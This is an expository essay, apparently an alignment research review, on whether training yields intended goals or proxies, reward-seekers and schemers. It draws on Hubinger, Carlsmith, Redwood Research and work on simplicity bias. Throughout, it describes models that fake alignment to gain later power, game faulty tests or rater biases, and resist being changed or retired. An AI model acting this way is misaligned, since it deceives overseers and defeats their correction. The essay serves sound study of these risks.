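John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect a match, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a wide range of learning systems would arrive at many of the high-level concepts people use, because these concepts summarize information that matters at a distance. For example, the exact position of each molecule in a gas soon stops affecting anything far away, but the gas's temperature and pressure continue to matter. A system that learned to predict the gas from outside would therefore find temperature and pressure useful, whatever its internal design. Networks trained separately,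 even on different data, often represent their inputs in similar ways, as we would expect if the hypothesis were true.

The hypothesis is more persuasive for concepts like trees and temperature than for values. People who agree about what a tree is may disagree about whether a tactful omission is dishonest. A model that predicts text from all of them has to represent several notions of honesty, but the developers want a particular one. Approval may be at least as natural a concept as honesty, since tracking what pleases people helps a system predict them. If the hypothesis is true, it helps explain why the model would have the intended concept, but it also implies that the model would have many of the rival concepts.

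### Learning concepts before goals

Hubinger and colleagues expected a network to acquire a proxy goal partly because it would start pursuing a goal before it could represent the training objective. Pretraining could reverse that order. A language model can already interpret instructions and represent common moral rules when fine-tuning begins, and predicting text may not have given it any lasting goal. If fine-tuning then makes the model pursue goals, there is little reason to expect a new proxy to form when a suitable concept already exists.

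The model's understanding doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose its goal is to follow instructions within ethical limits, as it understands those limits, and it misunderstands one of them. When this lowers its reward, gradient descent can correct the concept, and the goal improves too because it refers to that concept. In a comment, Kirk similarly predicts that a model's goals will share the representations of its world model, so they will become more accurate as the world model does. But if the model's goal is to make paperclips, a better understanding of ethics doesn't change that goal, so it matters a great deal which concept the goal refers to when it first forms.

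This argument requires some training examples in which the intended goal and its rivals call for different actions. Its supporters expect varied training to provide them, and they find it hard to think of a proxy that would match "follow instructions within ethical limits" on every task. That is reasonable for a goal like making paperclips, but less so for the rater's approval, which is related to the score on every task that a person rates. If raters have predictable biases, the model may also have learned about them during pretraining, so the concept of approval is available as early as the concept of ethics.

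The vagueness of the intended goal can also make precise proxies look simple by comparison, even though a developer who wants reasonable behaviour within broad limits has no exact target to miss. If the intended goal combined five concepts at 20 bits each, it would take 100 bits before counting their weights, while a reference to the rating would take only 20.

The model could avoid this extra complexity by referring to the whole combination at once, as "what the developers mean". This would take another 20-bit reference, whose content could become more precise as the model learned. It is uncertain whether a network would keep its goal connected to the concept as the concept improved. It might instead keep the rough version it began with as its goal and store the better version separately, as knowledge about what its developers want. The case for learning concepts first depends on whether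 keeping the goal connected is the easier change for gradient descent to make.

The argument also applies only where pretraining data is plentiful. Text contains many examples of people following instructions and discussing ethics. A system that controls a robot may have far less relevant data before it is trained to act, so it might acquire a goal while its concepts are still crude.

### Knowing a value and being moved by it

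Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accused Pope and Belrose of confusing the claim that an AI could work out what humans want with the claim that it would care. He said that nobody had disputed the first, and that the hard part was making the AI care. In his view, the people who invented birth control and ice cream were not mistaken about which actions spread their genes, and better knowledge of genetics would not have changed their motives.

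Soares also imagined an AI trained to reproduce the thinking of the mathematician John von Neumann from a detailed record of his thoughts. The AI might learn his habits of reasoning very well, then use them to notice that it was not human and to consider, as carefully as von Neumann would, whether it shared the motives of the people trying to use it. The same habits of reasoning can lead to different actions in a system with different motives.

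Pope replied in a comment under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that Soares had misread the essay. He said its claim was about the order in which a network learns concepts and how easily each can come to guide decisions. Pope thinks human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decision-making, so he expects an AI to become aligned long before it is capable enough to destroy civilization.

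This answers the charge that he had confused knowledge with motivation, but it doesn't yet show that the two are easy to connect. The essay's examples are mainly about moral judgement, such as language models' ability to evaluate complicated actions, and a model could evaluate actions correctly without using the result to choose its own. Comparing how readily fine-tuning connects different concepts to a model's choices would give better evidence.

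In *Matthew Barnett's shortform*, Barnett considers the possibility that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, understood morality without caring about it. He accepts that this is logically possible but finds it more plausible that the model's good behaviour had generalized in the ordinary way. That is a fair default for a model whose conduct agrees with its moral judgements across many situations. But the thousand neighbouring concepts would also agree across many situations. Barnett also says that GPT-4's behaviour does not immediately imply that AIs smarter than humans will be easy to align.

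The gap between knowing and caring may also depend on how an AI is built. Byrnes argues that a brain keeps its expectations separate from its desires. A person can predict what someone else will say without wanting to say it, and people imitate one another only when they have a motive. A pretrained language model produces the words it expects, so it imitates without needing a motive, and the distinction between its expectations and its desires is at best unclear.

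By learning how honest people write, such a model already partly learns to write honestly when the context calls for it. In a system with a separate component for values, training has to build the whole connection. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to be more like brains, learning continually from reward and planning with a world model, and he thinks the optimists' essay would not apply to them. If training stays close to how language models were trained in 2023, he finds many of the essay's claims plausible, along with many of the pessimists' claims.

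### When the ratings favour something else

Sam Marks, in a comment under Byrnes's post, accepts much of the optimists' case, agreeing that evolution is misleading about many aspects of alignment and that AI systems should have little difficulty imitating human value judgements. But he is concerned about the difference between being good and looking good to the people who evaluate the answers.

Marks imagines a model that learns during pretraining that its overseers have a thumbs-up button. Throughout fine-tuning, they press it exactly when they are happy. The model might come to value their happiness or the button press, and Marks thinks the two goals would be about equally simple for a model with a rich picture of the world. In the earlier illustration, each takes 20 bits to specify. He adds that a model can come to value the button press only once it knows that the button exists, so the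 problem might appear quite suddenly as models become more capable.

But if the overseers sometimes press the button for an answer that merely looks good, the intended goal fits the data worse than the other one. Marks points out that a helpful inductive bias won't save developers whose reward systematically prefers the wrong goal.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose that training in effect minimizes a sum of two costs, both measured in bits:

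total cost = length of the goal + misfit to the ratings

Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify and a goal of pleasing the rater takes 30, so simplicity favours the intended goal by 10 bits. Suppose also that developers collect 100,000 ratings, that 1% of them reward flattery over honesty, and that each of these adds one bit to the intended goal's misfit. Those 1,000 ratings add 1,000 bits, a hundred times the advantage from simplicity, and the first ten are enough to cancel it. Collecting more data increases the misfit but doesn't change the length of either goal.

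Real training doesn't follow this sum exactly. A penalty for moving away from pretrained behaviour limits how far the bad ratings can push the model, and developers can stop training before the model learns to exploit them. Marks agrees that stopping early might work, but he wants a stronger argument that the model's good behaviour would be robust by then. Developers can also correct ratings once they notice a pattern of errors.

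The intended goal could score worse even when the ratings contain no mistakes. Suppose developers want a model with something like human empathy and train it on ten million calculus problems. An empathetic model might spend some effort wondering whether this was the best use of its time or whether its supervisors thought well of it. A model that cared only about finishing the problems would avoid those distractions and score slightly higher. This effect could grow as developers train models on longer tasks with more freedom, because it becomes harder to predict which goals will score best.

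The objection also explains why a preference for simple solutions might help a model's abilities more than its goals. Suppose a model has learned a false rule that answers to problems about logarithms usually start with the digit 2. If it uses the rule to design a bridge, its calculations will conflict or the design will fail a test, and a capable model has reason to find the error whatever its goal is. If the model has instead learned to make people depend on it, no failed calculation will expose the error. To have a reason to correct it, the model would already have to want to match its developers' intentions, and training would first have to give it that desire.

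### How much a bias toward simple functions should reassure

In 2025, after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, supporters of the book and a critic debated a common argument that alignment is difficult because countless different AIs could pass any set of tests, so developers have no idea which one they will get. The critic thought this was a bad argument for a true conclusion, and also thought that advanced AI could well kill everyone. Because training strongly favours simple functions, and separate runs often give similar results, anyone making the argument has to explain why the simplest function that fits would be a bad one.

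The defenders replied that this moves the problem to the choice of data. Training data contain regularities that people don't notice, and a function that is simple for a network may look bizarre to its developers. Unless developers know how to choose data whose simplest explanation is the intended goal, a bias toward simplicity makes the result more predictable but doesn't make it safe. Hubinger similarly argues in the discussion under *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that humans and neural networks must share a good deal of simplicity bias, because both generalize well, but that this bias alone doesn't produce alignment.

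The defenders accepted that the bias was real, and the critic did not claim that it would be easy to align an AI far more capable than people. The two sides disagreed about how much developers can predict about a model from its training data.

The critic's strongest argument is that models are pretrained on human text. Developers don't have to list everything that people value, because a network trained to continue human writing picks up regularities that nobody stated, including many that the developers would have forgotten to specify. Developers can also read samples of the text to get a fair idea of what the model will imitate. Both advantages shrink when more of the training comes from rewards, or from text that other AIs produce too quickly for people to check. Unlike the unnoticed regularities in human writing, which may be part of what people value, those in a reward may be ways to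 score well without doing what the developers wanted.

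## The view that simplicity favours reward-seeking or scheming

A model that understands its own training can also score well with one general aim and the ability to work out what each task rewards. It doesn't need a separate drive for each kind of task, or the goal its developers intended. If the aim is reward itself, the model is a reward-seeker. A schemer has some other goal and behaves well in training because it expects this to give it influence it can later use to pursue that goal.

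In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued for expecting schemers on the grounds that they need only a very simple goal. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimated that if ordinary training methods produce an advanced model that has goals and understands its situation, there is about a 25% chance that it performs well in training in substantial part to gain power later. He gave simplicity little independent weight in that estimate.

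### Three models that behave alike

Hubinger assumes that developers keep adding training situations until a model can score well only if it fully understands what they reward. He mentions an agent that played a video game in which a gold coin was always at the right edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right, a mistake that developers can correct by moving the coin. He argues that three sorts of model would still get perfect scores after enough such corrections.

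An internally aligned model has the training objective built in as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what its developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model is a schemer. Hubinger compares them to three Christians, an analogy he credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. All three follow the Bible, so God could not tell them apart by checking whether they do, but their reasons differ. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he has studied it to learn what God wants, and Blaise Pascal because he fears hell.

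The inductive bias of training therefore helps determine which of these models it produces. Hubinger considers both high path dependence, where early steps largely determine the final network, and low path dependence, where they matter little. As evidence of high path dependence, he cites an experiment in which some copies of BERT, an early language model, generalized very differently from others after fine-tuning on the same data. His example of low path dependence is grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic makes little progress for a long time and then settles on an exactly correct method.

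### If the path of training matters

A model starts with rough proxies, such as moving to the right, and learns more about the world as training continues. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect its proxies before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because each further correction to a proxy brings a smaller gain than the last, and most of the early improvement comes from learning about the world. The model would therefore know more about what training rewards than its goals reflect.

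Gradient descent can then raise the score by connecting this knowledge to the model's actions, for example by replacing the proxies with a reference to what the developers want. But the reference has to pick out the right thing. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but sometimes a person. A model might similarly aim at whatever one particular employee says. Each such mistake lowers the score, so Hubinger expects the path to corrigible alignment to be long.

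The other way is to keep the proxies but extend their time horizon. A model whose goal is to collect coins in the current game would instead have the goal of collecting coins forever. If it understands training, it then has a reason to do exactly what training rewards, so that it survives unchanged and can collect coins later. Hubinger regards this as a small change with a large benefit. Since any long-term goal would produce the same behaviour in training, he expects the model to keep whichever proxy it happened to have.

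But if every long-term goal scores equally well, the reward doesn't favour keeping any particular one. Carlsmith points out that the goal might drift, or that training might keep changing it while the model pretends to be aligned. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme. Kirk's reply to Hubinger applies here too, since a schemer also has to work out what the developers want.

### If training finds the simplest fit

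When path dependence is low, Hubinger compares the models by the length of their goals, assuming they have the same world model and planning ability. An internally aligned model needs a full description of the training objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs the shortest reference that always picks out that objective. A schemer can use the shortest possible long-term goal, such as making paperclips. A more complex training objective makes the description and the reference longer, but not the schemer's goal.

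Hubinger expresses the schemer's advantage in bits. He thinks a modest change to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but developers may have to redesign training fundamentally to overcome one of 10,000. He doesn't claim to know which figure is closer to the truth.

Carlsmith tried to limit how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters. A schemer would save less than that, because it still needs the concept of honesty to pass as honest. As in the pointer argument, it could save only the parameters needed to use the concept as a goal.

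He thinks the best remaining version of the argument is that some concepts are easier to turn into goals than others, and that a schemer can use whichever is easiest. But if a network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how strongly training prefers simplicity. If simplicity matters because spare parameters can earn reward elsewhere, 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. If each extra bit halved a model's odds, 50 bits would favour the schemer by about 10¹⁵ to 1. Carlsmith finds the spare-parameter explanation more compelling and doesn't take for granted that training weighs models by their length. Because the two estimates are so far apart, evaluating the argument requires measuring how strongly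 training prefers simplicity as well as how simple the goals are.

If the preference for simplicity were very strong and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should also produce models with that goal even if every task concerned gold coins, which would be odd. One could reply that goals related to the training tasks are simpler for the model to adopt, but Carlsmith points out that this would also apply to reward and the developers' stated objective, since both are especially prominent in training. He adds that a preference for simple theories helps a network predict the world because true theories are often simple. But there is no true goal for the same preference to help it find, unless there are moral facts to discover.

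### Counting goals

A related argument relies on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. Making paperclips, making staples and spreading happiness could all motivate scheming if a model pursued them over the long term, whereas only a few goals lead a non-schemer to high reward. If every high-scoring model were equally likely, training would probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and hesitates to accept it, because training may be more likely to produce one class of models than another.

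Carlsmith compares the counting argument to guessing where a man went to eat. Suppose his city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that he ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if every cuisine is. Carlsmith relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many ways to be a schemer make scheming worth taking seriously but don't determine its probability.

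Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the reasoning behind such counts misuses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possible outcome and which they consider invalid in general. They argue that similar reasoning would predict overfitting, in which a network fits its training data but fails on new data. Far more functions fit only the training data than fit both, yet trained networks often do well on new data. Without the principle of indifference, Belrose and Pope see very little reason to worry about schemers.

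Carlsmith replied that his argument was meant for someone who doesn't know what training prefers. Learning that Bob went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses would tell us little about where he eats. Similarly, networks' success on new data is evidence against scheming only if whatever causes that success also disfavours schemers. An obvious candidate for that cause is a bias toward simple functions, which Hubinger argues favours schemers.

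The objection succeeds against the strict argument but is weaker against the hazy one, which gives no particular probability. Carlsmith's own arithmetic also shows that counting goals settles little. Suppose schemers' goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities. A hundred steps would then cancel the schemers' advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. But those steps can favour non-schemers only if schemers perform differently in some way.

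### Simplicity against speed

Scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending. Carlsmith imagines a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to pretend takes ten of them, it uses 0.1% of the network's computation. He thinks a simpler goal could reduce the parameters a schemer needs by at most a million, or 0.0001% of a network with a trillion. As a share of what the network has, the extra computation is a thousand times larger than the reduction in parameters, so he guesses that a bias toward speed would disfavour schemers more than a bias toward simplicity would favour them.

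He calls this calculation hazy. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion and reuse it. One per cent of a network's computation may also affect reward very differently from one per cent of its parameters.

Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that a preference for speed would protect developers from them. He cites an experiment with translation models in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He concludes that developers who want models that generalize will move away from speed and toward simplicity. But a smaller model has fewer parameters and also uses less computation. If simplicity means using few parameters, the same result could be evidence against a preference for simplicity.

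Penalizing the average length of a model's reasoning might help a little more. Hubinger expects a model under such a penalty to skip deception on easy inputs, where it is wasted effort, but perhaps not on inputs that already require long reasoning.

Carlsmith also doubts that a schemer would be as good at its tasks as a model that values them for their own sake. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he wants the pay to make paperclips. He would bet on the first to stack better, because that person has acquired many tastes and habits suited to bricks. These resemble cue-based drives, and a network with enough of them might do well without any general aim.

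### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

The behavioural selection model, a framework from December 2025, compares general aims with bundles of drives. It treats an AI model's decisions as the product of many internal patterns and predicts that training will strengthen a pattern when the actions it produces lead to its being reinforced. For example, a coding agent might earn reward by passing tests and getting a high rating from a second model. Its actions affect the test results and the rating, which determine the reward. The reward then strengthens the patterns that produced those actions, giving them more influence over what the agent does after training.

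A motive can aim at any point in this chain. A fitness-seeker aims at reward, at influence itself, or at something close to them. A schemer aims at something that influence would make possible later. A kludge is a collection of motives aimed at earlier points, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater, and may include a habit of writing whatever code will pass a faulty test. All three can earn the maximum reward. An agent with the intended goal earns less if the reward has errors, because an agent that wants correct code will fail the faulty test.

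In this framework, an implicit prior is anything else that affects the outcome, including simplicity, speed and the habits left by pretraining. The framework doesn't assume that training produces the highest-scoring motive, since training often ends before a model has tried every way to raise its score.

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that simplicity might favour fitness-seekers and schemers because each has a single goal that applies everywhere, so many different tasks can strengthen it. But a schemer also needs a mechanism that stops it from seeking fitness when doing so no longer serves its long-term goal. If training never uses this mechanism, it may disappear or never form, leaving a fitness-seeker.

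Simplicity doesn't favour one kind of fitness-seeker over the others, however. A model might want reward for a whole episode (a set of actions that share a reward), or only the reward that follows from its current action. If developers give a single reward at the end of each task, the two goals lead to the same behaviour. Another model might want to remain in use, even if that means getting less reward. Redwood Research suggests that developers could expose many reward-seekers by honestly offering them reward for bad behaviour. A model that wants to remain in use would refuse the offer, so training against the models they catch could leave developers with ones that are harder to detect.

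### Measuring the goal or the whole network

Hubinger compared goals only by their length. The behavioural selection model also includes the simplicity of the whole configuration of weights that a network uses to pursue a goal, which changes the case for each of the three views.

Suppose each drive in a kludge takes 30 bits, including the cue that triggers it. A general aim takes 20 bits, plus 5,000 bits of machinery to work out what each task rewards. A kludge of up to 167 drives is then shorter than the general aim and its machinery combined. A kludge of 1,000 drives takes 30,000 bits, about six times as many as the aim and machinery. If the network already needs the machinery for its tasks, the general aim adds only 20 bits, fewer than a single drive.

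Hubinger and colleagues' argument that proxies have short descriptions therefore doesn't imply that a large bundle of proxies is simple. Their argument about computation is a better reason to expect such a bundle, because a drive can respond to its cue without working out what leads to reward. A kludge is the closest counterpart in training to evolved drives. It is most likely where developers use a handful of reward functions, because a few drives are then enough. In a new kind of task, a kludge may have no suitable drive, and training would then strengthen any general aim that did better.

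The intended goal can also be a single general aim, so it may share the reward-seeker's advantage over a large kludge. A model with either goal needs to work out what a task calls for. Comparing whole configurations therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the reward-seeker unless the reward contains errors. To match those errors perfectly, a model with the intended goal would need an exception for each kind of error, while a reward-seeker that could recognize the errors would need none.

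Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning might require parameters of its own, which Hubinger's comparison leaves out. Counting them would make schemers look less simple than the length of their goals suggests. The number of extra parameters could still be small in a network that already makes long-term plans for its ordinary work.

### A toy model of when reward-seeking emerges

These comparisons treat training as a choice among finished networks. *Physics of RL* (2026) instead models how reward-seeking could spread during reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. It counts a model as reward-seeking if the model habitually reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. Researchers have seen such reasoning arise in practice, but a model can also learn actions that earn reward without thinking about reward.

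In a single training environment, the model's expected reward is

expected reward = *p* · *r* + (1 − *p*) · *l*

Here *p* is the probability that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt, *r* is its average reward when it does, and *l* is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the environment. Training can change all three. Each skill improves faster the more often the model uses it.

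Suppose that the model reasons about reward with probability *p* = 0.01, and that its success rate is *r* = 0.6 when it does and *l* = 0.4 when it relies on local skill. Suppose also that a separate parameter sets each of these three quantities through a sigmoid. Under plain gradient ascent, the gradient for the parameter that sets *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *l*), or about 0.002. The gradient for the parameter that sets *l* is (1 − *p*)*l*(1 − *l*), or about 0.24, which is 120 times as large. The local skill can therefore catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

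Training in more environments can reverse this. If learning to think about reward in one environment carries over to the others, but local skills don't, the pushes toward reward-seeking add up. With complete carry-over, 120 such environments would make the push toward reward-seeking about equal to the push toward local skills at the start. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at first, the more environments it needed to become dominant, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on log-log axes.

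The result depends on the assumptions about carry-over and skill, which nobody has yet tested directly. The model also doesn't penalise reasoning about reward. A commenter objected that if a reward-seeker still needs the local skill to do each task, improving that skill may help performance more than adding reasoning about reward. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. Following instructions might carry over too, so diverse training could favour general habits without favouring reward-seeking in particular. Because the definition of a reward-seeker covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, the toy model can't predict whether training would produce a schemer.

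The starting value of *p* also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model tries early can determine the solution it learns. If a model often follows instructions and rarely thinks about reward when heavy reinforcement learning begins, it will mostly practise following instructions at first. That strategy could then remain dominant even if reward-seeking would be the simpler way to score well on every task.

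## Where the bias toward simplicity comes from in networks and in genomes

The arguments so far assume some preference for simplicity and disagree about which goals it would favour. There are two main explanations for this preference. Gradient descent may learn simple functions sooner than complex ones, or simple functions may take up more of parameter space, in which case almost any search would tend to find them. The second explanation also applies to genomes, so the comparison with evolution depends partly on how much of the bias it accounts for.

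### Slow waves before fast ones

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce a curve that combined ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles and the fastest with 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and so contributed 100 times as much to the squared error. This tendency to learn low frequencies first is called spectral bias.

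They found a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. When they added rapidly varying noise to the training labels, the network learned the digits first and fitted the noise later, so its error on clean labels fell and then rose. Slowly varying noise did more harm, because the network learned it early.

Spectral bias also appears in larger image classifiers. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured it in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of photographs. Changes that made the CIFAR-10 networks more accurate tended to make the functions they learned rougher (higher in frequency) overall but smoother (lower in frequency) close to the examples of each class.

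### Why errors shrink at different speeds

A simplified model called a linearized network explains the order of learning. It assumes that a network's outputs change in exact proportion to changes in its parameters, which is nearly true when those changes are small.

Suppose such a network trains on a fixed set of examples, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Let *r* be the list of errors, each the output minus the label. Let *J* be a table with one row per example, which gives the rate at which that example's output changes with each parameter. With learning rate *η*, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

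Δ*θ* = −*η* *J*ᵀ*r*

This changes the outputs by *J*Δ*θ*, so the new errors are

*r*(new) = *r* − *η* *JJ*ᵀ*r* = (1 − *ηK*) *r*, where *K* = *JJ*ᵀ

The table *K* is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for a pair of examples measures how much a step that corrects one also changes the output for the other.

An eigenvector of *K* is a pattern of errors that *K* multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue *λ*. Any list of errors is a sum of such patterns. Each training step multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector by (1 − *ηλ*), so after *t* steps the fraction left is

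(1 − *ηλ*)ᵗ

For two similar images, the entry of *K* might be 0.505 for each image with itself and 0.495 for the pair. The eigenvector that moves both outputs in the same direction then has *λ* = 0.505 + 0.495 = 1, and the one that moves them in opposite directions has *λ* = 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error along the first eigenvector by 0.9 and the error along the second by 0.999. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the error along the first remains, compared with about 95% along the second.

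If both images have the label 1 and the network starts with outputs of 0, both outputs reach about 0.995 after 50 steps. If the labels are 1 and −1, the outputs reach only about 0.05 and −0.05 in that time, and they need roughly 5,300 steps to come within 0.5% of the labels. In this example, the network learns the smooth function, which gives similar inputs similar outputs, about a hundred times faster. A higher learning rate speeds up both cases, but training becomes unstable once *ηλ* exceeds 2 for any eigenvector, so the fastest pattern limits how much the slowest can be sped up.

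Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that neural network training can be divided in this way, with each direction learned at its own speed. They also showed that when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, networks with far more parameters than they need learn the sphere's equivalent of slow waves more easily than fast ones.

### Limits of the linear account

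The derivation assumes that *K* stays nearly constant. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a "lazy" regime, where this is true, from a "rich" one. In the lazy regime, a very wide network's parameters barely move from their starting values, and it learns no features specific to the data. In the rich regime it does learn such features, *K* changes during training, and a pattern that was slow to learn at first may become faster to learn. The rich regime is more relevant to how networks perform in practice.

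But the bias persists outside the lazy regime. Morwani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, wide networks with one hidden layer come to rely on a single feature that separates the classes with a straight boundary, even if many other features could separate them with a curved one.

In the linear account, spectral bias affects when a network learns something more than whether it does. With enough training steps, the error along every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue disappears. Spectral bias therefore has the greatest effect when training stops early, or when a quickly learned function already fits the data.

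The second case is the one that matters for proxies, because functions that agree on every training example have the same training errors. The network's output for a new input depends on *K*, because each step moves that output along with the outputs for training inputs that are similar under *K*. Once the training errors reach zero, the new output stops changing, whether or not it is what the developers wanted.

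The representation of the data determines which inputs count as similar. Rahaman and colleagues placed their training points along a flower-shaped curve and trained a network to learn waves along it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned high-frequency waves. Because the curve winds back and forth, a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve. A rule therefore has no fixed frequency, and the same wave can be hard to learn in one representation and easy in another.

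### What random parameters produce

Another experiment by Rahaman and colleagues links how fast a network learns a pattern to the volume of parameter space that produces it. They moved a trained network's parameters in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the learned function deteriorated sooner than the low-frequency parts, which suggests that the parameter settings that produce high frequencies occupy a smaller volume.

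Volume can be measured more directly without training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew parameters at random and recorded which function each network computed. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the parameters the function it produces. Their small network took seven binary inputs and gave one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

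Some functions appeared over and over in ten billion random draws, whereas if every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. A function's probability was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common function was about a tenth as likely as the most common. If this pattern holds for all the functions, the most common accounts for about 1% of draws, and probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude.

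All the common functions were simple. To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and estimated how far a compression method could shorten it. They got similar results with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how sensitive the function was to changes in its input.

### Why common outputs have short descriptions

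*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) had already given a general reason to expect this. The argument applies to any rule that turns a finite set of inputs into outputs. Someone who knows the rule can apply it to every input, count how often each output appears, and give the most common outputs the shortest codes. An output with probability *P*(*x*) can have a code of about 1 − log₂ *P*(*x*) bits. If one input in a thousand produces the output, its code needs about 11 bits.

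The code name is a description of the output, so the shortest description can't be much longer. In the notation of Kolmogorov complexity,

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*K*(*x* | map) + constant)

Here *K*(*x* | map) is the description length of *x* for someone who already has the map. (This *K* is unrelated to the kernel.) If the map has a short description, knowing it helps little in describing a complex output, so *K*(*x* | map) is close to the ordinary description length *K*(*x*).

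No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Dingle and colleagues therefore replace it with an estimate from compression, written *K̃*, and propose the approximate bound

*P*(*x*) ≲ 2^(−*aK̃*(*x*) − *b*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on the output. When *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves an output's maximum probability. Complex outputs must therefore be rare, but simple outputs can be rare too, because the bound sets no lower limit. The step from the exact inequality to this version is a conjecture, so it needs the support of tests.

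The map has to be simple and have many more inputs than outputs. It can be simple even for a network with a billion parameters, because the parameters are the map's input. The map itself is the procedure that runs the network, which takes only a short piece of code.

Dingle and colleagues also showed that a map can strongly favor some outputs without favoring simple ones. Their example violated the condition that the map itself be simple. It multiplied a string of 32 bits by a large table of random plus and minus ones, then recorded whether each resulting number was negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler, because the particular numbers in the table determined which outputs were common. When the researchers instead built the table from one simple row, shifting it one step further for each new row, the bias toward simple outputs appeared.

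### How strong the preference has to be

Complex functions far outnumber simple ones, and this could outweigh a preference for simple functions. The number of functions with a description length of *K* bits grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each function falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and random parameters produce functions of each complexity about equally often.

If the preference were slightly weaker, with each function's probability falling as 2^(−0.9*K*), functions of 120 bits would together be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

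Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether this difference affects trained networks. They again used functions of seven binary inputs, this time with a ten-layer network whose simplicity bias they could weaken by drawing its starting parameters from a wider range. With the narrow range, the probability of drawing a given function fell with its complexity almost exactly fast enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions. With the widest range, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but most random draws produced complex ones.

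They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and choosing one at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. On simple target functions, the networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than those with the weaker bias. The networks with the stronger bias often learned a function simpler than the target, while the others usually learned one that was too complex. Both did badly on very complex targets.

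In the networks with the narrow range, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's odds. This is relevant to the dispute over whether a schemer's advantage of 50 bits would matter, which depended on whether each extra bit halves a model's odds. Carlsmith notes that, if results like this are accurate, training could favour simple functions even before it starts to optimize for reward, though he hasn't investigated them in depth.

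But the experiments measured the complexity of a network's entire behaviour, not the length of its goal's description. A goal with a short description could require a complicated set of actions. Fine-tuning also starts from parameters that pretraining has already shaped, so the odds for random parameters may not apply to it. The halving of odds is therefore a serious possibility for goals, but these experiments don't establish it.

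### Architecture or gradient descent

If random parameters already tend to produce simple functions, gradient descent may add little to the simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues propose that training picks more or less at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. Training would then be more likely to find functions that occupy more of the parameter space, simply because more settings produce them.

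To check this, they compared how often training found particular functions with how often random sampling would find them, given the same training data. The frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. They used two variants of SGD because plain SGD didn't reach zero error on the task, and they approximated the sampling probabilities. They consider the evidence promising but say the question needs much more work.

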